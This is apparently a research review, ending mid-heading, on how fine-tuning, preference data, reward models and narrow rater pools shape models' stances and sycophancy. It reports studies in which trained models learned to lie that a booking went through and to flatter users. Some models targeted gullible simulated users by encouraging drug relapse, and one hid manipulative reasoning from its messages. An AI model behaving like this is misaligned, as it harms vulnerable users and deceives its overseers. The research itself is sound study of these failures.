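Bhatia and colleagues followed models through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then preference training. They started with four models that had only been pretrained: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned each on either WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations, or Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 synthetic instructions and answers. They saved copies of the models throughout training and asked each copy their 550 test questions. They recorded the size of each change in stance and its drift time, which is the fraction of training the change took to get close to its peak.

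SFT changed the models' stances quickly. On WildChat, the smaller Llama model's neutral score on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. On Alpaca, the same model's neutral score rose by only 0.01, while its support score rose by 0.15. This is because, among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's supported the topic. The makers of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold opinions. WildChat's neutrality comes largely from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 with human feedback, so raters' preferences may have reached the new models through its answers.

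Bhatia and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned models with PPO, DPO and SimPO on two standard preference datasets. UltraFeedback contains ratings by AI models, and HH-RLHF contains comparisons of how helpful and harmless answers are. Most stances moved little. With UltraFeedback, support on immigration rose by 0.11 under PPO, 0.02 under DPO and 0.18 under SimPO. The researchers call such changes minimal, which seems a little strong, since SimPO raised support on climate action by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised it on immigration.

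The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly took similar stances and differed in length, tone or style. If both answers to a question about immigration support it, the rater's choice between them doesn't indicate whether the model should.

To test this explanation, the researchers built pairs of answers that expressed very different values. A large Qwen model answered 9,453 prompts twice, once instructed to support a position and once to oppose it. In one version of the dataset, the supporting answer was always marked as preferred, and in the other, the opposing answer was. The table shows how far the smaller Llama model, already fine-tuned on WildChat, moved towards the preferred position.

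| Method | Immigration, support wins | Immigration, opposition wins | Abortion, support wins | Abortion, opposition wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

DPO could therefore overturn what SFT had taught. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens stances the model already leans towards and only partly instils others. This conclusion fits some topics better than others. On abortion, DPO moved the model slightly further towards opposition than towards support, although the model had hardly ever expressed opposition before.

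The paper attributes PPO's weak effect to the KL penalty, and a smaller penalty did allow more movement. Another possible reason is that PPO learns only from answers the model writes itself, and a model that usually declines to take sides produces few opinions to reward. Consistent with this, after training on Alpaca, which teaches a model to take sides, PPO on the opposing version raised opposition by 0.37 on immigration and by 0.54 on economic and social policy. Those figures need checking because the paper prints identical changes for a Llama and a Qwen model, so at least one set must be a mistake.

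The largest model in this study had 8 billion weights, but a Google DeepMind team reported a similar pattern in Gemini, a commercial model, in an informal update. Most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from reinforcement learning. The team had expected otherwise, and warned against assuming that the result holds for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

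### What a reward model inherits

Developers normally build a reward model by training an existing language model to produce scores, and some of the original model's leanings survive alongside the raters' influence. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as the answer. When one developer trained a reward model of each kind on the same preference data, the Llama-based one gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based one to versions of "Love".

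Across 54 wordings of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked words about agency (success, skill, capability) higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about communion (love, friends, relationships) higher. On average, the ten top-scoring words for the Gemma group included five about communion and none about agency, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama group. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever.

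The same split appeared in the underlying language models before any fine-tuning. Christian and colleagues also measured it with the rearranged formula behind DPO, which can express the difference between any two models as a reward that would turn one into the other. After adjusting for words that neither model would ever use, they compared every Llama 3 model of up to 70 billion weights with every Gemma 2 model. In all 21 pairings, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love". The gap generally grew with model size.

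More preference data reduced the inherited difference but did not reliably remove it. The researchers trained new reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. With a different dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mostly close the gap, and that was not enough to bring a reward model built on Qwen into line with the other two. Another team's reward models still showed a striking gap between Llama and Gemma after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, that team had used a method designed to preserve the language model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings.

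The base model can thus influence the result of RLHF in two ways. The KL penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, and the reward model's scores can reflect leanings from the base model it was built on. People who supply ratings cannot directly correct either effect. However, the study mostly scored single words, and a reward model that ranks "freedom" above "love" may not favour one side of an argument about immigration.

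### How rewarding approval teaches sycophancy

A reward model learns what raters approve of, including agreement for its own sake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a mistaken belief, and compare answers that endorse the belief with answers that correct it. If the endorsing answers get a higher average reward, light training will make endorsement more common. Under heavier training, a few endorsing answers with extremely high scores can matter more than the average.

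A mild bias among raters can train a model to endorse a mistaken belief almost every time. Suppose a model endorses the belief 30% of the time, and raters choose an endorsing answer over a correcting one in 60% of comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that preference corresponds to a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If every endorsing answer has this lead, the formula for the best solution raises endorsement from 30% to 39% when β is 1, and to 96% when β is 0.1.

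The bias could arise because raters find a supportive answer kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they are then judging whether the model agrees with them.

The researchers tested how often reward models favour answers that endorse a user's mistake. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed a user's wrong suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward favoured endorsement and rarer on the others. RLHF can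 therefore also teach a model to correct people, if raters reward correction.

Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief:

$$r_{corrected}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,A(x,y)$$

A is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if not, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement and a set of prompts in which the user is known to be wrong. No such set exists for contested values, and penalizing every answer that agrees with a user about immigration would just train the model to contradict people.

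#### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

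Before OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update, it did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

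OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, so it is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The episode does show that users' approval can fail as a way to test a model, as well as a reward for training it. The trial with users measured whether people liked the model, and a sycophantic model scores well on that measure.

#### A few susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other models. In one setting, the user asked for help with a booking that the system could not complete, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users asked political questions, and the model learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme.

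The most worrying results came from a setting like therapy, where users described urges such as returning to drug use. Most users gave good ratings to sound advice, but a minority, whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings when it encouraged the urge. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same targeting emerged when features other than gullibility distinguished the two groups.

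Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Adding safety data to the training improved test scores but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data. The researchers also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. A model's messages can also differ from its reasoning. One of these trained models wrote private reasoning about manipulating users and left it out of its messages, although written reasoning may not reflect what produced an answer.

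The study used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour, so it shows what such ratings can teach a model but not how often real people give them. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model normally has no information about which paid rater will judge its answer, whereas a user's messages reveal a lot about the person who will give the rating. With paid raters, the model can therefore learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

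### Does correction in words escape the problem?

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that the form of the question put to raters causes sycophancy. It holds that asking which of two answers is better reduces many considerations to one choice, and that agreement with the user still influences the choice because it is easy to notice. On this view, more ratings would never solve the problem, and developers should rely on negative corrections that say what an answer must not do. The paper is right that a single choice loses information, but its conclusion goes too far, because in Shapira and colleagues' tests, reward models trained on preferences gave correction a higher average score than agreement on most prompts.

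Evidence from the training of open models also suggests that sycophancy has causes other than ratings. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model versions from five families, covering pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They used multiple-choice questions and tested two kinds of pressure separately. In some prompts, a claim about the answer, such as "I think the answer is B", came before the question. In others, the user objected after the model had answered.

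A model changes its answer only if the pressure exceeds its lead over the alternative. Yao and colleagues therefore measured both:

$$\text{lead}=\log\frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{suggested answer})},\qquad \text{push}=\text{lead before}-\text{lead after}$$

If a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.80 and the user's suggested answer 0.10, its own answer leads by 2.1, measured as the natural log of the ratio between them. A user's claim that shifts this lead by 1.5 will not change the answer, but the same shift would reverse probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, where the lead is 0.5. Post-training roughly doubled the typical lead in some models and multiplied it twentyfold in others, without a matching rise in accuracy. A trained model may therefore change its answer less often while giving the user's claim just as much weight, and the larger lead makes both right and wrong answers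 harder to change.

Claims placed before the question swayed even models that had only been pretrained, and a professor's claim swayed them more than one from a stranger with a poor record. But these models mostly kept their correct answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every model with further training gave way to this objection more often than its pretrained original, and the increase had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT version gave way most often and direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced the tendency, but in the OLMo 2 family the tendency grew at each stage of training.

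The trained models changed their answers even more often when the user named an alternative. When the user replied "I think the answer is X", where X was wrong, the models switched to X in 61–100% of cases where they had been right. When the same sentence came before the question, the figure was 12–52%. Several models changed their firmest answers about as often as their weakest.

Imitating example answers can therefore be enough to teach a model to back down. Yao and colleagues could not identify which examples were responsible, but conversations in which an assistant apologises and changes its answer are an obvious possibility. Some example answers also come from existing models, as OpenAI acknowledges in its account of its own training, and may pass on sycophancy those models learned from ratings. The tests used factual questions and mostly models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so they do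 not show whether moral and political answers follow the same pattern.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a method that trains a model directly on users' comments, without first turning them into scores. If people praise answers that agree with them, the model can learn to associate agreement with praise, just as it could from a thumbs-up. Self-distillation on follow-up messages carries a similar risk.

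Developers can check the claims in a correction made in words, which they cannot do with a rating. If a correction says that a town's clinics are full, a developer can find out whether they are. Developers can also give less weight to complaints that offer no reason. But this helps only if somebody does the checking before training.

### Ratings, example answers and follow-up messages compared

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and a ranking of four answers carries up to log₂ 24, or 4.6 bits. A 100-word written answer carries about 230 bits if the model gives each word a probability of 0.2. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes comments as richer than scores and easier to produce than complete answers.

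Most of those 230 bits concern the choice of words, so the extra information is not necessarily about values. But when two answers differ only in stance, the single bit from comparing them is about the stance. Bhatia and colleagues' synthetic pairs worked for much the same reason.

In the table below, E marks entries based on measurements or documented practice, and A marks those based on reasoning from how the method works.

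| | Ratings | Example answers | Follow-up messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information per judgment | At most one bit for a choice between two answers (A) | Often hundreds of bits, mostly about wording (A) | Anything from a bare complaint to a full argument (E) |
| Who chooses the alternatives | Usually a model, which writes the answers to compare (E) | The writer, within the developer's instructions (E) | A model writes the first answer, and the user can propose any other (A) |
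| Whether reasons are visible | No, unless the developer also asks for them (A) | Only if the writer includes them (A) | Only if the user gives them, and many do not (E) |
| Effect on stated values | Small with standard data, but can be large if the answers take opposite sides (E) | Large and early (E) | Unknown |
| Reach | Everyone who uses the new version, though the effect can differ between users (E) | Everyone who uses the new version, often on other topics too (E) | Everyone who uses the new version, if the developer trains a shared model (A) |
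| Persistence | Until later training changes it (A) | Largely survives standard preference training (E) | Can reverse quickly when the messages do (E) |

The evidence behind these entries varies in strength. Bhatia and colleagues used several models and two preference datasets to test whether the effects of example answers persist, whereas the entry for follow-up messages is based on a simulated user whose tastes the researchers reversed. The finding that ratings can affect users differently also comes from a simulation.

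None of these studies had the same people correct the same answers by all three methods. A developer could show a group several answers about immigration and ask each person to pick one, reply to it and write a better one. The developer could then train a separate copy of the model on each kind of feedback and ask all the copies new questions to see how much of the group's view each method had passed on. Including questions on which the group was factually mistaken would show which copy had learned to agree with them.

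## Who gives the feedback, and why a small group leaves its mark

Whichever method a developer uses, the model can learn only from the people whose feedback the developer collects and uses. Outsiders know little about who those people are for current models. The fullest records date from 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic described the workers who helped train their early RLHF models.

### The first rating pools

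OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the contractors who produced the training data also did the main evaluations. Nineteen of them answered an anonymous survey. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of those who gave a nationality, and Americans 17%. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and nine in ten had a university degree.

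OpenAI selected these contractors partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked answers, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgments on each task. In a section titled "Who are we aligning to?", the researchers count themselves, the contractors, and the customers who supplied the prompts among the people whose preferences the model reflects. Most of those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

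Very little of this work concerned values. About 1.1% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for a moral judgment. If that share holds for all 33,207 prompts, about 365 asked for one, or nine per contractor. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so the reward model may have learned from just one person's ranking on a given moral question.

One result suggests that the small team did little harm. Reward models trained on the choices of four fifths of the contractors predicted the other contractors' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. But all the contractors had passed the same selection process. Most of the prompts were also ordinary writing tasks, so a reward model could get every moral question wrong and lose only about one point of accuracy.

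Anthropic gave its raters more freedom. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), it recruited workers in the United States, mainly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn, largely using their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful. The researchers found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. They judged these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept a selected group for the rest of the project. Workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of a sample of about 320 comparisons.

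A headcount overstates the size of such a pool. If person i supplies a share sᵢ of the data, the pool is as concentrated as one with this many equal contributors:

$$k_{eff}=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

If 20 people supply 80% of the data, the whole group is equivalent to at most 31 people contributing equally, however many others supply the rest. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes a related project in which 324 workers tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of two replies. About 50 of them made 80% of the attempts, so the 324 workers were equivalent to at most 77 equal contributors. Of the 115 who answered a survey, one was Hispanic and two were 65 or older. Two thirds of the workers had a college degree, twice the national share.

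These choices can affect models trained after the projects ended. Anthropic released comparisons from its early work as HH-RLHF, one of the two preference datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used in 2025. Anyone who trains a model on HH-RLHF today is training it partly on the judgments of a few prolific workers from several years ago.

### Who does the rating now

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published two reports based partly on leaked documents. One, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations. They summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique several possible replies. Sometimes they also see a summary of the user's saved memories. They follow written guides on what makes a good reply, including a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and check for flattery and for language that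 makes ChatGPT sound human. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review.

Some OpenAI projects are much larger. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) cites an internal document showing that a project can include more than 10,000 contractors. Several contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work, which the rules forbid. Another worker, who had trained models for various companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Random choices pull a measured preference towards 50%. Secret use of AI is a bigger problem when counting raters, because a hundred people who consult the same chatbot may contribute little more than that chatbot's opinion.

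Poor working conditions can also affect ratings. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 US data workers, whose median pay was $15 an hour. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task said it was often too short for accurate work. About 87% regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained to do. The union campaigns for these workers, so people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Still, someone with too little time to weigh two arguments about immigration may judge them by length or tone.

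Users are a much larger potential source of feedback. ChatGPT has more than 900 million of them, and anyone can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Over three quarters were between 18 and 34, and 63% were men. Of those surveyed, 76% had given a thumbs rating, the most common kind of feedback, and 29% had written comments. Daily users were more likely to give thumbs ratings, and people who had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments, but both associations were weak.

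People who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, describe how the model handled their own task or report a fault. Social or ethical concern was the least common of the listed motives. Respondents who had given none of these kinds of feedback most often said they had not known they could. Cooper and Zafiroglu sought out people who had given feedback, so their figures do not measure how many users give it. The survey is also more than three years old. But the buttons necessarily exclude people who avoid chatbots, even if a chatbot's answers affect them.

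OpenAI does not publish how many users give feedback or what they are like. Leading laboratories do not routinely publish the ages, nationalities or politics of their paid raters, how unevenly the work is divided, or how much weight each source of feedback gets in training. OpenAI's 2022 paper gave several of these details for one early model. The public learned how many contractors worked on OpenAI's recent projects from a leak.

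### Four kinds of narrowness

A feedback population can be narrow in several ways, and more feedback does not cure all of them.

| Kind of narrowness | Example | What more ratings from the same source would do |
|---|---|---|
| Few people | InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors | Very little, once each person has given many |
| A few people doing most of the work | The 20 or so workers behind 80% of Anthropic's data | Very little, if the same people supply them |
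| People unlike the users | Frequent users and AI enthusiasts pressing feedback buttons | Measure the wrong group's preferences more precisely |
| Instructions that replace raters' own judgment | Detailed guides on how ChatGPT should sound | Record the guide's position more often |

Feedback from many people can still reflect the opinions of only a few. Ten thousand contractors applying one guide may disagree about borderline cases, but on anything the guide settles, their feedback reflects the opinions of the people who wrote it. Almost all the papers on training large language models that Kirk and colleagues reviewed used crowdworkers for training or evaluation, but researchers could shape the feedback through their guidelines. In at least 13 papers, the researchers also did some of the work themselves, such as writing starter questions or evaluating answers.

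InstructGPT shows how much the instructions given to contractors can affect their rankings. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first while collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders without changing their own views. OpenAI had also told contractors to reward humility about what the model knew, and its researchers suspect that this taught InstructGPT to hedge even when a question had a clear answer.

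Instructions can also improve feedback. Raters may reward flattery when left to their own judgment, and OpenAI's current guides are meant to prevent that. A rule against flattery is easier to defend than a rule about which side of the immigration debate sounds reasonable, but both make raters agree more. High agreement between raters can therefore mean that an answer is plainly better, that the raters are alike, or that they are following the same rule.

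### What 40,000 ratings are worth

Two ratings from one person tell a developer less than ratings from two people, because the same tastes lie behind both. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If n ratings come from people who each give m of them, and ratings from the same person have a correlation of r, the effective sample size is:

$$n_{eff}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

If r is 0, each rating counts in full, and if r is 1, each person always makes the same choice, so only the number of people matters. If r is 0.1 and the pool is evenly split between two positions, individual raters will typically choose the first between about a third and two thirds of the time, which is a fairly mild difference in taste.

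Even so, the difference matters a great deal when each person gives many ratings. With 40,000 ratings from 40 people, m is 1,000 and the effective sample size is

$$\frac{40{,}000}{1+999\times 0.1}\approx 396$$

With 40,000 ratings from 4,000 people, each person gives only 10 ratings (m = 10), and the effective sample size is about 21,000. A developer who only counted ratings would think the two datasets equally informative. More ratings from the original 40 people would hardly help, because their effective sample size can never exceed 40/0.1, or 400.

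For contested values, r may be well above 0.1, because someone who opposes immigration will tend to prefer the more restrictive answer whatever the question about it. If r is 0.5, the ratings from 40 people are worth only about 80 independent ones. The formula also assumes that everyone gives the same number of ratings, and unequal workloads like those at Anthropic reduce that number further.

A larger effective sample reduces random error, but it cannot correct a lopsided pool. Suppose 45% of the public prefers an answer that favours a pause in immigration, while 70% of the people in the kind of pool a developer recruits from prefer it. The expected squared error in the developer's estimate of public opinion has two parts:

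$$\text{error}^2=(0.70-0.45)^2+\frac{0.70\times0.30}{n_{eff}}$$

With an effective sample of 396, the second part corresponds to a random error of about 2.3 percentage points. With 21,000, it falls to about 0.3 points. The first part remains 25 points in both cases, so hiring more people of the same kind makes the developer's estimate more precise without correcting this error.

### How training enlarges a small lead

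A reward model that fits the raters' choices perfectly still records only how they split. The next stage of RLHF can make the language model far more one-sided than the people who trained it. Let p be the share of raters who prefer the first of two answers. An exact Bradley–Terry fit gives that answer a lead of ln(p/(1−p)) in reward. Putting this lead into the formula for the best solution to RLHF gives:

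$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here q₀ and q are how often the model gives the first answer before and after RLHF, counting only cases in which it gives one of the two. Training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose the model starts with even odds, β is 0.1, and 60% of raters prefer the first answer. The raters' odds are 1.5 to 1, so the model's odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and it gives the first answer 98% of the time.

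| Raters who prefer the answer | Model's share when β = 1 | When β = 0.5 | When β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | Over 99% |

In the immigration example, a model trained on the whole public's choices at a strength of 0.1 would favour a pause about 12% of the time, while one trained on the lopsided pool would favour it over 99% of the time. The 25-point gap between raters and public would grow to about 88 points between the two models. A representative pool would not prevent this amplification, since even the model trained on the whole public would greatly underrepresent the 45% who prefer a pause.

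Amplification also magnifies random sampling error. Suppose the public is evenly split between two answers and a developer recruits raters fairly. With an effective sample of 396, the measured share choosing the first answer will usually fall within about five points of 50%. At a strength of 0.1, an error of that size could lead the model to give the first answer as little as 12% or as much as 88% of the time. With an effective sample of 21,000, the range is only 43% to 57%. So the chance make-up of a 40-person team could decide which side of an evenly divided question the model usually takes.

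These calculations assume that raters choose on the stance alone, that the reward model matches their split exactly, and that training reaches the best solution under the penalty. In practice, raters also respond to accuracy, length and tone, which can bring the measured split closer to even. Training also often stops early. If it stops when the log-odds have moved a fifth of the way to the optimum, a 60% preference produces a share of 69% instead of 98%. Raising β to 0.5 has the same effect. OpenAI used a β of only 0.02 for InstructGPT, which would amplify preferences even more at the optimum, but training ran for a fixed number of attempts and may have ended well before reaching it.

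The starting model matters as well. If it initially gives the raters' preferred answer only 1% of the time, a 60% preference at a penalty strength of 0.1 raises that share to 37%, so it is still the less common answer. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme result preference collapse, in which minority preferences have almost no effect on the model's answers. They show that it can occur even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. With no penalty, a split of 51% to 49% is enough to make the model always give the majority's answer.

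Xiao and colleagues also checked whether two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, met the conditions for collapse. They had each model write two answers to the same prompt and compared the probabilities it gave them. Very often one answer was far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. When the starting probabilities are this unequal, the KL penalty can preserve the original model's preference and override the raters'. Part of the imbalance probably comes from length, because each extra word lowers the probability of the whole answer. Thousands of other answers may also take the same stance as an improbable one, so these measurements do not show that a minority's position had disappeared.

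According to Xiao and colleagues, early stopping reduces the bias but cannot remove it, because training is moving toward a biased solution. They propose a different penalty that would make the model's answers match the raters' split. They also point out that real reward models tend to overfit their data and so exaggerate preferences, and that a suitable β can then partly correct the scores.

The formula is a poor predictor of any particular training run, because in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments DPO could shift stances a long way while PPO often barely moved them. But it shows which way optimisation pushes and how little of the raters' disagreement may remain afterwards.

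### What a single score leaves out

A choice between two answers records which one a person prefers, but not how much it matters to them. This can hurt a minority with strong reasons for its preference. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the example of a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Information about Pell Grants, US government grants for students in financial need, matters a great deal to low-income students but is of little use to others.

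Suppose, with invented numbers, that low-income students are 20% of users and value an answer about Pell Grants 10 points more than one without it, on the Bradley–Terry scale. The other 80% prefer the shorter answer by 1 point. Averaged over everyone, the longer answer is better by 1.2 points:

$$0.2\times 10-0.8\times 1=1.2$$

The raters' choices point the other way. Almost all the low-income students choose the longer answer, but only 27% of the others do, so it wins about 42% of comparisons:

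$$0.2\times\sigma(10)+0.8\times\sigma(-1)\approx0.42$$

A reward model fitted to these comparisons will score the answer without the grants higher. If the language model started with even odds of mentioning the grants and was trained with a KL strength of 0.1, it would end up mentioning them only about 3% of the time. The minority's strong preference gets so little weight because a person who badly needs an answer can do no more than choose it every time.

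*Distributional Preference Learning* shows that ordinary preference learning acts like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The reward model has no information about which group each rater belongs to, so it cannot distinguish a mildly divided population from one in which a few people care intensely. Anthropic's early interface asked workers how strongly they preferred an answer, but the researchers used this information only to discard the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. OpenAI's researchers recognised the problem and suggested that raters from a minority might deserve more weight when a text particularly affects that minority.

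*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) considers a population with several types of user, each with its own reward function. If everyone must share one model, the natural target is the average reward across the types, weighted by the size of each type. Standard DPO does not maximise that average. Like RLHF, it treats the comparisons as if they all came from one person with slightly inconsistent tastes.

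Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how badly this can go. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and compare the best average utility any model could achieve with what a training method achieves. The method's distortion is the worst value of this ratio over all possible populations:

$$\text{distortion}=\max_{\text{populations}}\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility after training}}$$

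A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always serves the average user as well as possible. The results depend on s, a measure of how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If s is 5, someone who gives one answer a utility of 1 and the other a utility of 0 will choose the first 99.3% of the time.

If each user supplies only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below about s/2. When s is 5, the exact bound is about 2.5, so even the best method would deliver only about 40% of the achievable average utility in the least favourable population. When s is large, the worst-case distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about twice this bound, even with no limit on how far the model may move from its starting point. With such a limit, their distortion can grow exponentially with s, and it has no upper bound if the developer picks the two answers in each comparison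 in a correlated way. Another training method, Nash learning from human feedback, keeps distortion close to the lowest possible level.

These are worst cases, and a real population could be much easier to serve. But Gölz and colleagues assume an unlimited number of ratings from people drawn fairly from the whole user population. So a developer that fixes all four kinds of narrowness but reduces everyone's choices to one score could still train a model that serves its average user poorly.

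## What experiments and cases show about narrow feedback

Solaiman and Dennison used positions they had written themselves to change what GPT-3 said about politics and beauty, so a very small group can be enough to change what a model says. Their experiment doesn't show how much it matters who is in the group. Testing that would require training the same model several times, on equal amounts of feedback from different people, and comparing the results.

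### Training the same models on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They paid 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers. Each person rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings.

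All the prompts touched on gender, and many were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The answers came from a small model without safety filters. To vary the answers, the researchers sometimes told the model to reply as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

About three people rated each answer, and in 85% of cases they gave it different ratings. Some of this disagreement was between groups, such as men and women. Ali and colleagues report it as odds ratios, which compare one group's odds of giving a higher rating with another's. An odds ratio of 0.82 for men compared with women means that if half of the women call an answer toxic, about 45% of the men do, a difference of about 5 percentage points, not 18. The last column of the table converts every significant difference in the same way.

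| Groups compared | Quality | Odds ratio | If 50% of the first group agree, share of the second who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, then men | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Women, then men | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 44% |
| Liberals, then conservatives | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Liberals, then conservatives | Sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| White, then Black participants | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
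| White, then Black participants | Sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
| Ages 18–30, then 51–60 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

These seven differences came from 70 comparisons and were all significant at about the 1% level, where chance alone would produce fewer than one. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities, and liberals and conservatives did not differ on toxicity.

The researchers then used DPO to train separate copies of seven open models, which had 1 to 14 billion weights each. For example, one copy learned only from women's toxicity ratings and another from the same number of men's ratings. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, judged the copies' answers.

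Copies trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers 4.9 percentage points more often than copies trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between copies trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 4.6 points. Copies trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than copies trained on men's. Changing whose toxicity ratings a model learned from did not significantly change its emotional awareness, or vice versa.

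Whether gaps of 3 to 5 points are large depends on the total effect of training. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, and the gap between the copies trained on women's and men's ratings is about a seventh of that. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised the share of aware answers by 8.3 points, and the political gap is more than half of that. Both comparisons are rough because the copies trained on single groups had less data.

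### Why lenient raters can produce weaker training

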